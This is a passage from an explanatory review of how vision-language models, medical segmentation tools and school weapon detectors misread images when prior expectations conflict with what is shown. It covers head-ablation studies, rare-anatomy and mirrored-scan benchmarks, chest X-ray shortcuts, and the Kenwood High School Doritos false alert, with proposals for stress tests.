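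This shows that the two kinds of answer correspond to different internal states, and that researchers can move a model from one to the other. But the vector comes from two differently worded questions, so it may change which question the model answers rather than how it weighs the evidence. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues instead built vectors from differences between edited and ordinary pictures. Even at the best layer, these raised accuracy on recoloured objects by only 1.4–3.4 points in three models, though the models already scored 84–88% and had limited room to improve.

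### Removing the heads that carry the prior

In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) asked five models two questions about the same recoloured object: "What color is this strawberry here?" and "What color is a strawberry usually?" Accuracy on the second question was 18–56%, compared with 92–96% when the object had its normal colour. They then looked for the components that produce each kind of answer, using only the pictures for which a model answered both questions correctly.

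They then copied the output of one attention head at a time from one run to the other. To measure the effect, they used the model's score for the usual colour minus its score for the visible colour:

restoration = (patched difference − original difference) ÷ (source difference − original difference)

Suppose the difference is −4 for the "here" question and +2 for the "usually" question, a gap of 6. If copying a head's output from the "usually" run into the "here" run raises the difference to −1, it closes half of that gap, so the head's restoration score is 3 ÷ 6, or 0.5.

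Most heads had almost no effect. Only 2.5–4.8% stood out, and some of these pushed against the copied answer. Lietzow and colleagues switched off all the heads that pushed towards it (1.6–3.8% of the total) at once and counted how often the model changed to the competing colour.

| Model | Pictures used, of 467 | Heads switched off | Usual-colour answers changed (%) | Visible-colour answers changed (%) |
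|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 73 | 9 of 576 | 84.9 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 212 | 21 of 784 | 68.4 | 2.4 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 80 | 24 of 1,024 | 75.0 | 7.5 |
| PaliGemma 3B | 121 | 8 of 208 | 95.9 | 0.8 |
| PaliGemma 10B | 177 | 12 of 672 | 88.7 | 1.7 |

Without these heads, the models mostly named the visible colour, whichever question they received. Lietzow and colleagues conclude that the models answer from the picture by default and must actively override this to answer from the prior. A few heads late in the network write the answer colour directly. Most of the others seem to control which information gets through. In the Qwen and LLaVA models, they shift attention from the picture to the text when the question is about the usual colour.

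The result extends beyond colour. The researchers repeated the procedure on scenes such as a snowplough clearing sand, where the competing answers are "snow" and "sand". Switching off the heads changed 38–59% of the prior-based answers and 4–14% of the picture-based ones. The difference was significant in four of the five models, though each had only 17 to 33 usable scenes.

The word "default" may be too strong, however. Comparing two questions about one picture helps find heads that respond to the word "usually", but it is poorly suited to finding heads that read colour. Lietzow and colleagues therefore also ran the search with the question fixed and the object's colour changed. In the Qwen and LLaVA models, switching off the heads found this way changed 9–41% of the visible-colour answers and less than 4% of the usual-colour answers, the reverse of the original pattern. In the PaliGemma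 models, usual-colour answers were still easier to disrupt. Lietzow and colleagues point out that even 41% is well below the 68–96% in the main experiment, so answers from the picture seem harder to disrupt, but in at least three of the models they also depend on particular heads.

### Larger models and longer answers

The models that Lietzow and colleagues tested have 3 to 10 billion parameters, and larger ones may settle conflicts differently. In tests by Nooralahzadeh and colleagues, larger models in two families made fewer errors about colour. InternVL2 favoured the visible colour over the usual one in 58% of cases with 8 billion parameters and 87% with 26 billion. For Qwen2-VL, the figure was 75% with 7 billion and 96% with 72 billion. The researchers did not look for override heads.

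Outside researchers cannot run these experiments on closed models because they have no access to the models' internal values. The experiments also involve answers of about one word, and mostly examine the moment when the model chooses that word. A model that reasons at length before answering has many more opportunities to rely on the picture or on its prior expectations.

### Why colours and counts give opposite results

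Models in the colour experiments often follow the picture even when the question is about what is usual, while the counting experiments show the reverse, with models often following the prior even when asked about the picture.

The wording of the questions alone does not explain this difference. The models that Golovanevsky and colleagues studied named the visible colour of "this" object more than 80% of the time, but those that Alzahrani and colleagues tested counted the parts of "this" subject correctly only about half the time. The picture can also influence answers about what is usual when the questions concern body parts, as Frank and Allaway found with lionesses and manes.

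The selection of examples explains some of the difference. Lietzow and colleagues excluded every picture for which the model wrongly gave the usual colour when asked about the picture, so their analysis could not include the kind of error seen in counting. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues kept such pictures, and models gave the usual colour in 4–42% of cases, depending on the model. Every model still gave the visible colour most of the time, so selection can't be the whole explanation either.

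Conspicuousness is a more promising explanation. Recolouring affects most of the object, whereas an extra leg is small and looks like the others. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) used obviously odd scenes, such as a wolf howling at the sun, and asked two models to complete sentences like "The wolf is howling at the". The picture usually outweighed the prior there too, and the models favoured the usual completion in only about a quarter of cases. But in Sun and colleagues' tests with cropped images, making the parts easier to see did not help models count them.

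Counting legs is also harder than recognising a colour, because a model can recognise a colour from almost any part of an object but has to find every leg and tell them apart. The prior about leg number may be stronger too, since unripe strawberries are green or white, while almost no dog has five legs.

One experiment could separate most of these explanations. Researchers would show the same models two edited pictures of one zebra, the first with a plain brown leg and the second with a fifth, striped leg. Both edits would contradict the prior and cover about the same area. Researchers would ask about the pictured zebra and about zebras in general, include unedited pictures, and keep every answer. If models missed the brown leg as often as the extra one, poor visibility would be the likely cause. If they reported the brown leg but missed the fifth leg, researchers would then show them an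 invented creature with five legs. Counting its legs correctly would point to the prior as the cause of the earlier error, while miscounting them would point to weak counting.

Lietzow and colleagues propose a similar design that pairs each of the two questions with both ordinary and edited pictures, to test whether the heads they identified have an extra effect when there is a conflict. Switching off the heads found using colour while a model counts the zebra's legs would test whether the same mechanism is involved. If the answer changed from "four" to "five", those heads would also be carrying the prior about legs.

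## Tests on medical images with rare anatomy, mirrored scans and spliced MRI

Most of the conflict images described so far were made with an image editor or generator, so the editing could have caused some of the errors. Unedited medical scans can also conflict with what is expected, because some people have unusual anatomy. About one person in 500 has a horseshoe kidney, in which the two kidneys are joined at their lower ends, and roughly one baby in 800 to 2,700 has an extra finger or toe. Misreading a scan of such a person can lead to the wrong treatment.

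### Extra fingers and fused kidneys

*6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2025) matches 100 real images of rare anatomy with 100 of typical anatomy. The images include photographs, X-rays, ultrasound images, MRI scans and CT scans, which show cross-sections of the body reconstructed from X-rays. The 34 questions are simple, such as how many kidneys there are or which side of the body the tip of the heart is on. For the rare images, the right answer always differs from the usual one. The researchers removed any markings that would have revealed the answer.

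The 25 vision-language models averaged 71% accuracy on typical anatomy and 28% on rare anatomy, a gap of 43 percentage points. Three medical students with little radiology experience had a gap of eight points. The table lists accuracy and prior-following errors in per cent, and the gap in percentage points, for the students and some of the models.

| | Typical | Rare | Gap | Prior-following errors |
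|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 91.2 | 83.0 | 8.2 | 11.7 |
| GPT-5 | 79.9 | 43.9 | 36.0 | 49.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.1 | 40.8 | 26.3 | 48.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.0 | 40.0 | 41.0 | 50.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 43.9 | 37.0 | 6.9 | 41.2 |
| MedGemma 4B | 69.9 | 33.0 | 36.9 | 44.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 81.1 | 26.0 | 55.1 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 78.0 | 25.9 | 52.1 | 66.2 |
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 71.0 | 25.0 | 46.0 | 62.1 |
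| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 87.0 | 18.0 | 69.0 | 76.0 |

Gemma 3 4B had the smallest gap between typical and rare anatomy of the 25 models, but only because it also got most of the typical images wrong. MedGemma 4B, a medical model with the same architecture, scored 26 points higher than Gemma on typical anatomy and four points lower on rare anatomy. Medical training may have improved recognition of typical anatomy without improving detection of exceptions.

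On rare anatomy, the largest Qwen3-VL scored only 0.9 points higher than the smallest, despite having more than 100 times as many parameters. Adjusting how long GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet could reason changed their scores by at most 4 points. A warning that the image might show unusual anatomy raised the scores of seven of eight models by 4 to 14 points and lowered the score of the eighth by 6.

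The models answered "five" for 74% of the images with extra fingers or toes, and "two" for 96% of the images with fused kidneys. The kidney figure is harder to interpret because doctors describe a horseshoe kidney as two fused kidneys, so "two" is a defensible answer in a way that "five" is not for a hand with six fingers.

Poor image quality probably doesn't explain the errors. The students could read most of the images, and the gap remained when Mayer and colleagues degraded all the images equally. The models also rarely expressed doubt. When allowed to answer "Unsure", they did so for an average of 3.1% of the typical images and 2.5% of the rare ones, so the answer didn't help identify unusual anatomy.

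The general-purpose models all date from 2025. Newer ones do much better on Vo and colleagues' similar test with animals and logos, so they would probably do better here too.

### Boxes, hints and cautious answers

A model might detect the sixth finger and still write "five" because that is the usual phrase. To test this, Mayer and colleagues had two models draw a box around every part to be counted. Gemini 2.5 Pro drew the right number of boxes for 83.7% of the typical images but 9.9% of the rare ones. Qwen3-VL 235B did so for 57.5% and 18.0%, respectively. The prior therefore affected the boxes as well as the written answers, although a language model still produced the box coordinates.

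In another experiment, the prompt stated that the image probably showed unusual anatomy, named an unusual answer, and instructed the model to deviate from it only if the image gave direct evidence. GPT-5's accuracy on rare anatomy rose from 44% to 95%, but this means little because the prompt contained the right answer. The drop in its accuracy on typical anatomy, from 80% to 42%, is more informative because the hint there was false and the image contradicted it. A mistaken note in a patient's file could have a similar effect.

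Asking whether anything looked atypical did not work either. Most of the ten models tested answered "yes" for the majority of the typical images, though some of those answers may have been right because some of the images may contain unrelated abnormalities. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "yes" for 99 of the 100 images of rare anatomy, but named the relevant abnormality in only about a third of those answers.

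Mayer and colleagues also wrote questions about treatment for 70 of the images. One question showed an ultrasound scan of a pregnancy and asked whether one resuscitation team would be enough for the delivery, which depends on the number of babies. All three models tested did better on the rare images than on the typical ones, the reverse of the usual pattern. GPT-5 chose correctly for 88.6% of the rare images and 22.9% of the typical ones. The models tended to choose the more cautious option, which was right for rare anatomy and wrong for typical anatomy. A test with only rare cases would therefore have made GPT-5 look nearly as good as a specialist. Always choosing the cautious option would give an average of 50% over the two groups. GPT-5 averaged 56%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 61% and Llama 4 Maverick 49%.

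### Mirrored CT scans

Segmentation programs mark which parts of a scan belong to which organ. The widely used TotalSegmentator labels 117 structures in CT scans, and doctors and researchers use its output to measure organs and plan radiotherapy. In *Mirror Stress Test of TotalSegmentator and CADS*, Rassekh (2026) tested whether TotalSegmentator and a second program, CADS, recognise organs by appearance or by position.

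Developers often flip training images from left to right to add variety. TotalSegmentator's developers did not, because a flipped left kidney looks like a right kidney and its label would be wrong. CADS was also trained without flipped scans. Neither program therefore had much training on scans with the liver on the left.

Rassekh used a consistency test, so nobody had to mark the organs by hand. The program segments the original scan and a mirrored copy. Rassekh then flips the second output back and compares it with the first, voxel by voxel (a voxel is a three-dimensional pixel). The measure of agreement for each organ is the Dice score:

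Dice = 2 × voxels labelled as the organ in both outputs ÷ (voxels labelled in the first output + voxels labelled in the second)

If the first output marks 1,000 voxels as spleen, the second marks 800, and 600 voxels are in both, the score is (2 × 600) ÷ (1,000 + 800), or 0.67. A score of 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no overlap.

TotalSegmentator processed 180 scans, 60 from each of three public collections, and CADS processed 120 of them. The table gives the range of average scores across the three collections.

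| Organ | TotalSegmentator | CADS |
|---|---|---|
| Spleen | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gallbladder | 0.00–0.01 | 0.00 |
| Liver | 0.36–0.40 | 0.33–0.39 |
| Stomach | 0.48–0.55 | 0.48–0.55 |
| Aorta | 0.75–0.79 | 0.74–0.76 |
| Colon | 0.84–0.88 | 0.88–0.91 |

In one example scan from Rassekh, both programs labeled the liver as the spleen and the spleen as the liver. These are prior-following errors, since the programs put each label where that organ usually lies. The liver extends across the middle of the body, which may be why its scores did not fall to zero. The programs had much less trouble with organs near the middle, such as the heart, and with large ones with a distinctive shape, such as the colon.

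Rassekh noticed the pattern in the first two collections and, before testing the third, wrote down that the finding would count as confirmed if the median score was below 0.1 for the spleen and below 0.5 for the liver. The medians were 0.000 and 0.398. The two programs also had difficulty with the same scans, with a correlation of 0.83 between their liver scores.

The programs switched the left and right labels in essentially every kidney voxel that they found in both runs. The switched labels are correct, because "left" and "right" refer to sides of the patient's body, and mirroring a scan moves each kidney to the other side. The switch shows only that the programs name kidneys by position, whereas a liver has the same name on either side.

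About one person in 10,000 has situs inversus, in which the organs of the chest and abdomen form a mirror image of the usual arrangement. The condition's rarity doesn't excuse the errors, because a whole CT scan provides strong evidence of where the liver is. But a mirrored scan only approximates a real case, since people with situs inversus may also have other anomalies and differently arranged blood vessels. Rassekh proposes checking the prediction on a small set of real cases.

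The condition is rare, so few patients are at risk, but neither program gives any warning when it fails. Training on flipped scans with the left and right labels swapped might solve the problem. Rassekh did not test this, and the lack of flipped scans in training is only the likely cause.

### Organ names and left–right questions

*Your other Left!* (Wolf, Hillenhagen and colleagues, 2025) tested four vision-language models on rotated and flipped CT slices, with questions such as "Is the left kidney below the stomach?" Half of the correct answers were "yes", and all four models scored about 50%, the same as guessing. Newer models have since replaced them.

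On questions about left and right, GPT-4o's answers matched the picture 50.6% of the time and standard anatomy 75.7% of the time, although the prompt told it to answer from the image. Ambiguity may explain part of this gap. Radiologists use "right" for the patient's right, and in that sense the liver is to the right of the stomach however someone turns the picture. But "above" and "below" referred only to the picture, and judging by the overall scores, the models did no better on those questions.

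In a further experiment, Wolf and colleagues put a letter, number or coloured dot on each organ and included it in the question, as in "Is the left kidney (A) below the stomach (B)?" The markers alone were enough to answer the question, but the best model scored only about 60%. When the question left out the organs' names and asked only whether A was below B, GPT-4o scored more than 85%. Pixtral, an open model, scored more than 75% with coloured dots.

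The organ names therefore made an easy question hard. In Alzahrani and colleagues' counting tests, replacing "parrot" with "animal" hardly changed accuracy, because the picture alone was enough to trigger the prior. The difference may be because these models recognised parrots much more easily than organs in a rotated CT slice, so only the organ's name could trigger the prior.

### Spliced MRI scans

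Sun and colleagues spliced brain scans so that the tumour comes from a different MRI setting than its surroundings. The two settings, T1 and T2-FLAIR, differ in how bright a tumour looks compared with the tissue around it. Both scans show the same patient and are aligned, so only the contrast inside the tumour is wrong. The researchers made 2,502 such images from 1,251 patients and tested models on 250 of them.

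The eight models averaged 53.4% accuracy on ordinary scans and 34.6% on spliced ones. Of their answers about spliced scans, 59.2% matched the expectation that the whole picture comes from a single setting. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 60.8% on ordinary scans to 31.5% on spliced ones. No model exceeded 50% on both kinds of scan. Gemma 3 12B did best on the spliced scans (66.8%) but was right about only 31.1% of the ordinary ones, so it probably reported a mismatch too often.

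Showing the models an enlarged view of the tumour raised their average accuracy on spliced scans by 5.3 points. It also reduced errors in which they gave the expected answer instead of what the scan showed by 10.5 points. The other 5.2 points of that reduction became vague or unclassifiable answers, which may be an improvement in medicine if they lead someone to look at the scan again.

The prompts stated the usual fact first, as in the rest of this test, and no scanner would produce such an image. The low scores on ordinary scans also suggest that the models had little understanding of the settings. The experiment is a better test of whether a model would notice a corrupted or manipulated scan than of how well it would diagnose a tumour.

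### Chest drains and hospital markers

The best-known failures in medical imaging came from classifiers that relied on something other than the disease. In a collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, air collects between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it by inserting a tube called a chest drain, which is easy to see on an X-ray.

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a classifier trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. They measured its AUC, the probability that it scores a random X-ray with the condition higher than a random one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect ranking. For collapsed lungs, the AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without.

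The classifier's overall score looked good because 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain. But patients with a drain are already being treated, while an untreated collapsed lung can be fatal, so the classifier was worst at finding the patients who most needed to be found. As with the waterbirds on land, failures on a rare group had little effect on the average.

Drains can also distort comparisons between groups of patients. According to *Slicing Through Bias* (2024), a classifier for collapsed lungs performed significantly differently for men and women, but not when the test set had a balanced number of drains. An uneven distribution of drains apparently caused much of the difference.

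A classifier can also do poorly on a group simply because the group is rare in its training data. When Oakden-Rayner and colleagues removed three quarters of the dolphin images from a training set of everyday photographs, accuracy on dolphins fell by 14 points, while accuracy on marine mammals as a whole fell by only four.

Classifiers can also use the hospital an X-ray came from as a shortcut, as with the pneumonia classifier mentioned earlier. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) studied this problem with 158,323 chest X-rays from three hospital systems. At Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 34.2% of the X-rays were positive for pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Sorting the X-rays by hospital, without using the images, gave an AUC of 0.861.

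A network correctly identified the source of 99.95% of X-rays from the NIH and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. Covering the metal token that marks left or right would not have prevented this, since most regions of the image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

A pneumonia classifier trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those two hospitals, but 0.815 at a third hospital system, in Indiana. To find out why, Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in how pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. When both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, the AUC was 0.739 at the training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 at the training hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of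 its X-rays showed pneumonia, but the contrast is good evidence that the classifier was using the hospital as a cue.

Such shortcuts are avoidable. Oakden-Rayner, Jones and colleagues later tested an algorithm trained on a much wider range of findings, in *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?* It had an AUC of 0.981 for simple collapsed lungs and 0.997 for tension pneumothorax, an especially dangerous form of collapsed lung, and its performance stayed high in several clinically important subgroups.

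Newer systems still need to be checked on subgroups. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that medical vision-language models can also fail on particular findings even when their average accuracy looks acceptable.

### What radiologists overlook

Experts also miss things they do not expect. Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013), in *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, asked 24 radiologists to search CT scans for lung nodules, small growths that can be cancer. In the last case, they inserted a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, and 83% of the radiologists did not see it. Eye tracking showed that most of those who missed it had looked straight at it.

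The review *Inattentional blindness in medicine* found five studies of this effect in radiology. Some used medically relevant findings, such as a large breast mass, instead of a gorilla, which has no medical meaning and is harmless to ignore. The review also notes that finding one abnormality can make radiologists less likely to notice another.

The students still have an advantage on rare anatomy despite the gorilla result, because they were asked directly about the unusual part, while the radiologists were looking for nodules and nobody asked them about gorillas. The gorilla result is closer to that of the vision-language model, which rarely mentioned swapped image quarters unless asked whether the picture looked natural. A medical test therefore needs open questions as well as direct ones.

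### What a medical stress test needs

The rare cases should come from real patients, and doctors should have confirmed each diagnosis using more than the single image the model receives, such as the full scan or surgery. Each rare case needs a matched typical case, because otherwise a model could pass by always choosing the cautious answer. Mirrored scans are easy to add because they need no reference answers, but they can't replace real scans of patients with situs inversus.

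The test should separate the effects of devices and markers from those of disease. For collapsed lungs, it should score four groups separately: patients with the condition and a drain, with only the condition, with only a drain, and with neither. Every hospital and scanner should contribute sick and healthy patients in equal proportions, and at least one hospital should have supplied no training images.

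This works only for cues somebody has listed. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found the drain problem when a radiologist looked through the classifier's mistakes. They also tried to find it automatically by grouping X-rays that the network represented in similar ways. In the group with many errors, 17% of the collapsed lungs had a drain, compared with 84% in the group with few errors. The same method did not separate a collection of bone X-rays into useful groups, so it can support a specialist's review but not replace it.

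Laterality (which side of the body something is on) needs its own checks. Questions should state whether "left" means the patient's left or the left of the picture. For segmentation, Rassekh suggests checking the position of the liver and spleen before anyone uses the output. If they are on unexpected sides, either the patient has unusual anatomy or someone has flipped the file. The check has to locate the organs without relying on the program under test, because in the mirrored example that program put the liver label where the liver usually lies.

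Specialists should provide the reference answers. Software extracted the labels in the public chest X-ray collection from written reports, and some images labelled as showing a collapsed lung were taken after treatment. The 2026 study of medical vision-language models therefore repeated its main test on images in which a radiologist had outlined every collapsed lung. Students got about one in six of the rare images wrong, which is too many for a reference standard, but their answers are useful for comparison.

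Finally, unusual cases should be referred to a human reader, and the test should measure how well this works. The models answer "Unsure" too rarely to be relied on for this, and asking them whether anything is atypical flags too many normal scans. Even a much better filter would produce many false alarms. If a system flagged every horseshoe kidney and only 5% of other scans, about 25 of every 26 flags would be false. The flag should therefore identify the organ and what seems wrong with it, because a radiologist searching for something else may look straight at the problem and miss it.

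## Records of surveillance systems that misread ordinary scenes

School gun detectors send suspicious images to human reviewers, as medical systems should do with unusual scans. At Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, reviewers correctly cancelled a false alert, but armed police came anyway. The school district published a timeline and the state's inspector general for education investigated, so readers can distinguish the detector's mistake from the mistakes people made afterwards.

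### The alert at Kenwood High School

The detector is Omnilert Gun Detect, made by a company in Virginia. The software searches footage from ordinary security cameras for objects that resemble firearms (Matthews, 2026, *What is Omnilalert?*). Omnilert's staff review alerts above a set threshold before passing them to the school district. The district's safety staff then either cancel each alert or validate it and notify the police.

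On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was outside the school with friends after football practice. He had been eating a bag of Doritos. Baltimore County Public Schools (2025) gave the following timeline in its *October 28, 2025 Staff & Community Update*.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues an alert for review |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two district safety officials and a police department representative review the alert and cancel it |
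| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after school hours |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

The students describe the rest in a lawsuit, which Simpson (2026) summarises in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*. They allege that eight officers arrived in at least six cars, several with guns drawn, ordered Allen and three friends to their knees, and handcuffed and searched them. The officers found no weapon, and according to the students, one of them said, "It's the Omnilert."

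### What the detector got wrong

According to The Baltimore Banner, the inspector general's November 2025 report attributes the alert to the position and angle of Allen's hand, which was near his hip or pocket and held an "unidentified item that extended slightly beyond the fingers". The inspector general found that the bag itself had not set off the alert. Omnilert's spokesperson emphasised the bag more, telling the newspaper that the lighting, the bag's colouring and the way Allen held it made it resemble a gun, and that most people would still think so. Allen said the image police showed him looked like a bag of chips.

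Both explanations may be partly right. If the bag was clearly visible, the image contained a semantic conflict, because the hand looked as if it held a gun while the surface of the object looked like a snack bag. If only a corner of the bag was showing, the image may simply have been unclear. Omnilert declined to share the image, citing its privacy policy, so outsiders can't tell which it was.

Taking the setting into account could have helped only to a limited extent. Teenagers waiting for a ride home are far more likely to be holding snacks than guns, but a detector that reported fewer guns in such settings would also miss more real ones.

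The preceding few seconds of video would be more useful. If they showed Allen eating from the bag, they would be strong evidence that the object wasn't a gun, without making the detector less sensitive to guns in general. Omnilert sent the district a short video along with the image, and the district's reviewers canceled the alert within two minutes. Omnilert's reviewers had looked at the image and forwarded it as a possible gun. The published accounts don't explain why the two groups disagreed, or whether the software uses earlier frames.

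Allen is Black, and his grandfather believes racial bias played a part. The inspector general found no bias, reasoning that the software analyzes a moving object and not a person's race or gender. Comparing false-alert rates between groups of students would provide stronger evidence, because a network can respond to a cue that nobody intended it to use, as the pneumonia classifiers did with the hospital.

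### Why police came after the cancellation

Fifteen people received the Kenwood alert, five from the school system and ten from the police department. Under the district's procedure, only its safety staff decide whether to call the police, and other administrators receive alerts for their information. The principal nevertheless treated the alert as active.

The principal had opened the alert from a text message, watched the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The inspector general found that zooming in on a phone could cause a user to overlook the cancellation message. The principal told investigators that she noticed it only after police had cleared the school grounds. The students allege that she sent a screenshot of the original alert to the school's officer without checking whether it was still active, and that the officers who came had not seen the cancellation.

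Training was another weakness. Investigators heard that principals had received in-person training before the system went live, but couldn't verify this because the district provided no attendance records. A district spokesperson first said the principal had followed protocol, then clarified that administrators should contact the central safety office. The inspector general also warned that the district loses control over alert notifications once police are involved, as WMAR reported in *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*.

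The superintendent said the program "did what it was supposed to do", according to GovTech in *AI Monitoring Mistake at Baltimore Schools Sparks Controversy*. Omnilert called the alert a "false positive" but said the system had responded as designed. This is a reasonable defence of the first step, since the software is meant to send doubtful images to people, but a poor one of the whole arrangement, because the way the alert appeared on a phone contributed to the armed response. The district later retrained its administrators and accepted the inspector general's recommendations, which included reviewing how many people receive alerts and having staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages.

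The four students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials on 17 November 2026. *Students sue Baltimore County schools* (Griffith, 2026) quotes their allegation that officials introduced the technology with "no standards or protocols" to protect against false alerts. The students want damages and a court order barring the county and its schools from using such systems until they have adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

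### How false alerts add up

The district says that Omnilert uses more than 7,000 of its cameras. Suppose each camera produces just one false alert a year:

7,000 ÷ 365 ≈ 19 false alerts a day

The inspector general counted 9,500 cameras, which would raise the figure to 26.

The software probably flags more objects than the recorded cases suggest. The inspector general found that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged. Of the alerts that reached the district between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required notifying the police. At these rates, of 10,000 flagged objects, about 400 would reach the district as alerts and fewer than four would require notifying the police.

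The Banner reported that the district's staff received "thousands" of alerts. If that means at least 2,000 in two years, the software must have flagged at least 50,000 objects, or about 68 a day. With 7,000 cameras, that would be 3.6 flagged objects per camera per year.

The students' lawsuit cites the same investigation for its claim that more than 99% of alerts were false positives, but Matthews points out that some alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. The definition of a false positive also affects comparisons between districts. The security director of Charles County, also in Maryland, told the Banner that his district had had no false positives with Omnilert, yet he described contacting the parents of flagged students who had been playing with toy weapons. His count would be different if every alert without a real gun were considered false. Charles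 County sends alerts only to its security team, which would have prevented the Kenwood principal's mistake.

Base rates also affect what a confidence score means. The students allege that the software reported a 90% probability of a gun, according to *Lawyers' Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* (2026), published by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents them. Suppose a detector's percentages are accurate on a collection of images in which half show a gun. A score of 90% then corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 9. If only one in 1,000 comparable images from school cameras shows a gun, the odds that an image with this score shows one are 9 to 999, a probability of about 0.9%.

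Having a person look at that image would still be sensible, because people could die if a gun were missed. But an officer who hears "90%" will expect a gun, even though more than 99 of 100 such cases would involve none. These numbers are invented, and the accounts of the Kenwood case don't explain how Omnilert calculates its percentage.

Mistakes in responding to alerts also add up. If the district receives 1,000 alerts a year, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance that someone acts on it after it is cancelled, police would go to a school by mistake about once a year.

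### Other misreadings

On 9 December 2025, a different product, ZeroEyes, flagged a student's clarinet as a gun at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Florida. According to Zalaznick's *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun*, the alert described a man in camouflage with a suspected weapon "in the position of a shouldered rifle". The school went into lockdown and an officer searched classrooms. Dispatchers then told him that, on closer review of the image, the rifle might be a band instrument. WKMG News 6 (2025), which obtained the police report, adds in *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet* that the boy was also wearing a tactical vest.

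The clothing, the pose and the long, thin outline all suggested a rifle, but the object's details and the setting, a school with a band, suggested a clarinet. According to TechSpot, the principal asked parents to talk to their children about the dangers of pretending to have a weapon, so the resemblance may have been deliberate. As at Kenwood, the way a student held a harmless object contributed to the alert.

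Pictures of things can also cause false alerts. In November 2018, a camera system in Ningbo, China, that identified jaywalkers by their faces logged the businesswoman Dong Mingzhu as a jaywalker after photographing her face in an advertisement on the side of a bus. The system matched the face correctly but did not distinguish a picture from a person. People can make a similar mistake. According to the newsletter article *Can AI Stop School Shootings?*, a school employee in Washington state saw a picture of a person with a gun in an email from ZeroEyes, took it for a live threat and set off a lockdown.

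Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) includes an anecdote about US Marines who got past a system trained to detect people. They somersaulted, hid under a cardboard box and dressed up as a fir tree.

A much more serious miss occurred at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025, when a student shot and killed a 16-year-old girl. Omnilert's system was running but did not issue an alert before the shooting began. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Legal Brief*, Omnilert says the gunman was not close enough to the cameras. An injured student has sued, alleging that the company did not adequately disclose how distance, lighting, camera placement and weapon visibility limit its system. If Omnilert's explanation is correct, the system failed because it had too little visual evidence, not because of a semantic conflict.

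Some reports also describe successes. *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* (Carder, 2026) mentions a detection system that identified six real firearms in one school district. A Baltimore County councilman said officials had shown him cases in which Omnilert helped prevent bad outcomes, but the district gave no details in its statement.

### What incident records leave out

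Incidents become public mainly when something dramatic follows. The clarinet alert led to a lockdown, but few people would have heard of it if a reviewer had dismissed it within seconds. Misses are even harder to count. If a student carries a gun past a camera undetected and never fires it, there may be no record. Calculating a detection rate from the six detected firearms would therefore require knowing how many others passed the cameras.

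Outsiders cannot establish the cause of an error inside a closed product either. Researchers could test whether Allen's hand position caused the error by editing the image to change only the hand or only the bag, but they would need the image and access to the detector. School-level data may also remain private. The Maryland Center for School Safety (2025) states in its *MCSS Interim Report 2025* that its two-year study of weapon detection will leave out information about individual schools, which state law protects.

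Undark (2026) reports in *As more schools turn to AI weapons detection, questions persist* that there is little to no empirical evidence that AI has prevented a shooting in a real-world setting such as a school. Whether the detectors can recognise guns is a separate question, which a controlled test could answer. Omnilert has a designation under the federal SAFETY Act, according to The Kansas City Defender, but this is no substitute for published error rates. The Act limits the liability of companies that sell approved anti-terrorism technology.

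### What a surveillance stress test needs

A test of a surveillance system needs harmless scenes matched with similar scenes that contain a weapon. Replica guns can stand in for real ones because the two rarely look different on camera.

| Scene | Correct output |
|---|---|
| Snack bags, phones, umbrellas and instruments held like weapons | No alert |
| The same objects held normally | No alert |
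| Replica guns held openly, partly hidden or at a distance | Alert |
| Posters, clothes and screens that show people or guns | No alert, and no person logged |
| People in camouflage or costumes without a weapon | No alert |
| The same people with a replica gun | Alert |
| People crouching, crawling or partly covered, for systems that detect people | Person detected |

Testers should stage these scenes in front of the cameras the school already uses, at different distances and times of day. Clear photographs taken at eye level would not show whether the detector can tell a bag from a pistol in dusk footage from a camera above a door. Testers should report errors separately for each kind of scene and use the same alert threshold throughout, because raising it reduces false alerts but makes the detector miss more guns.

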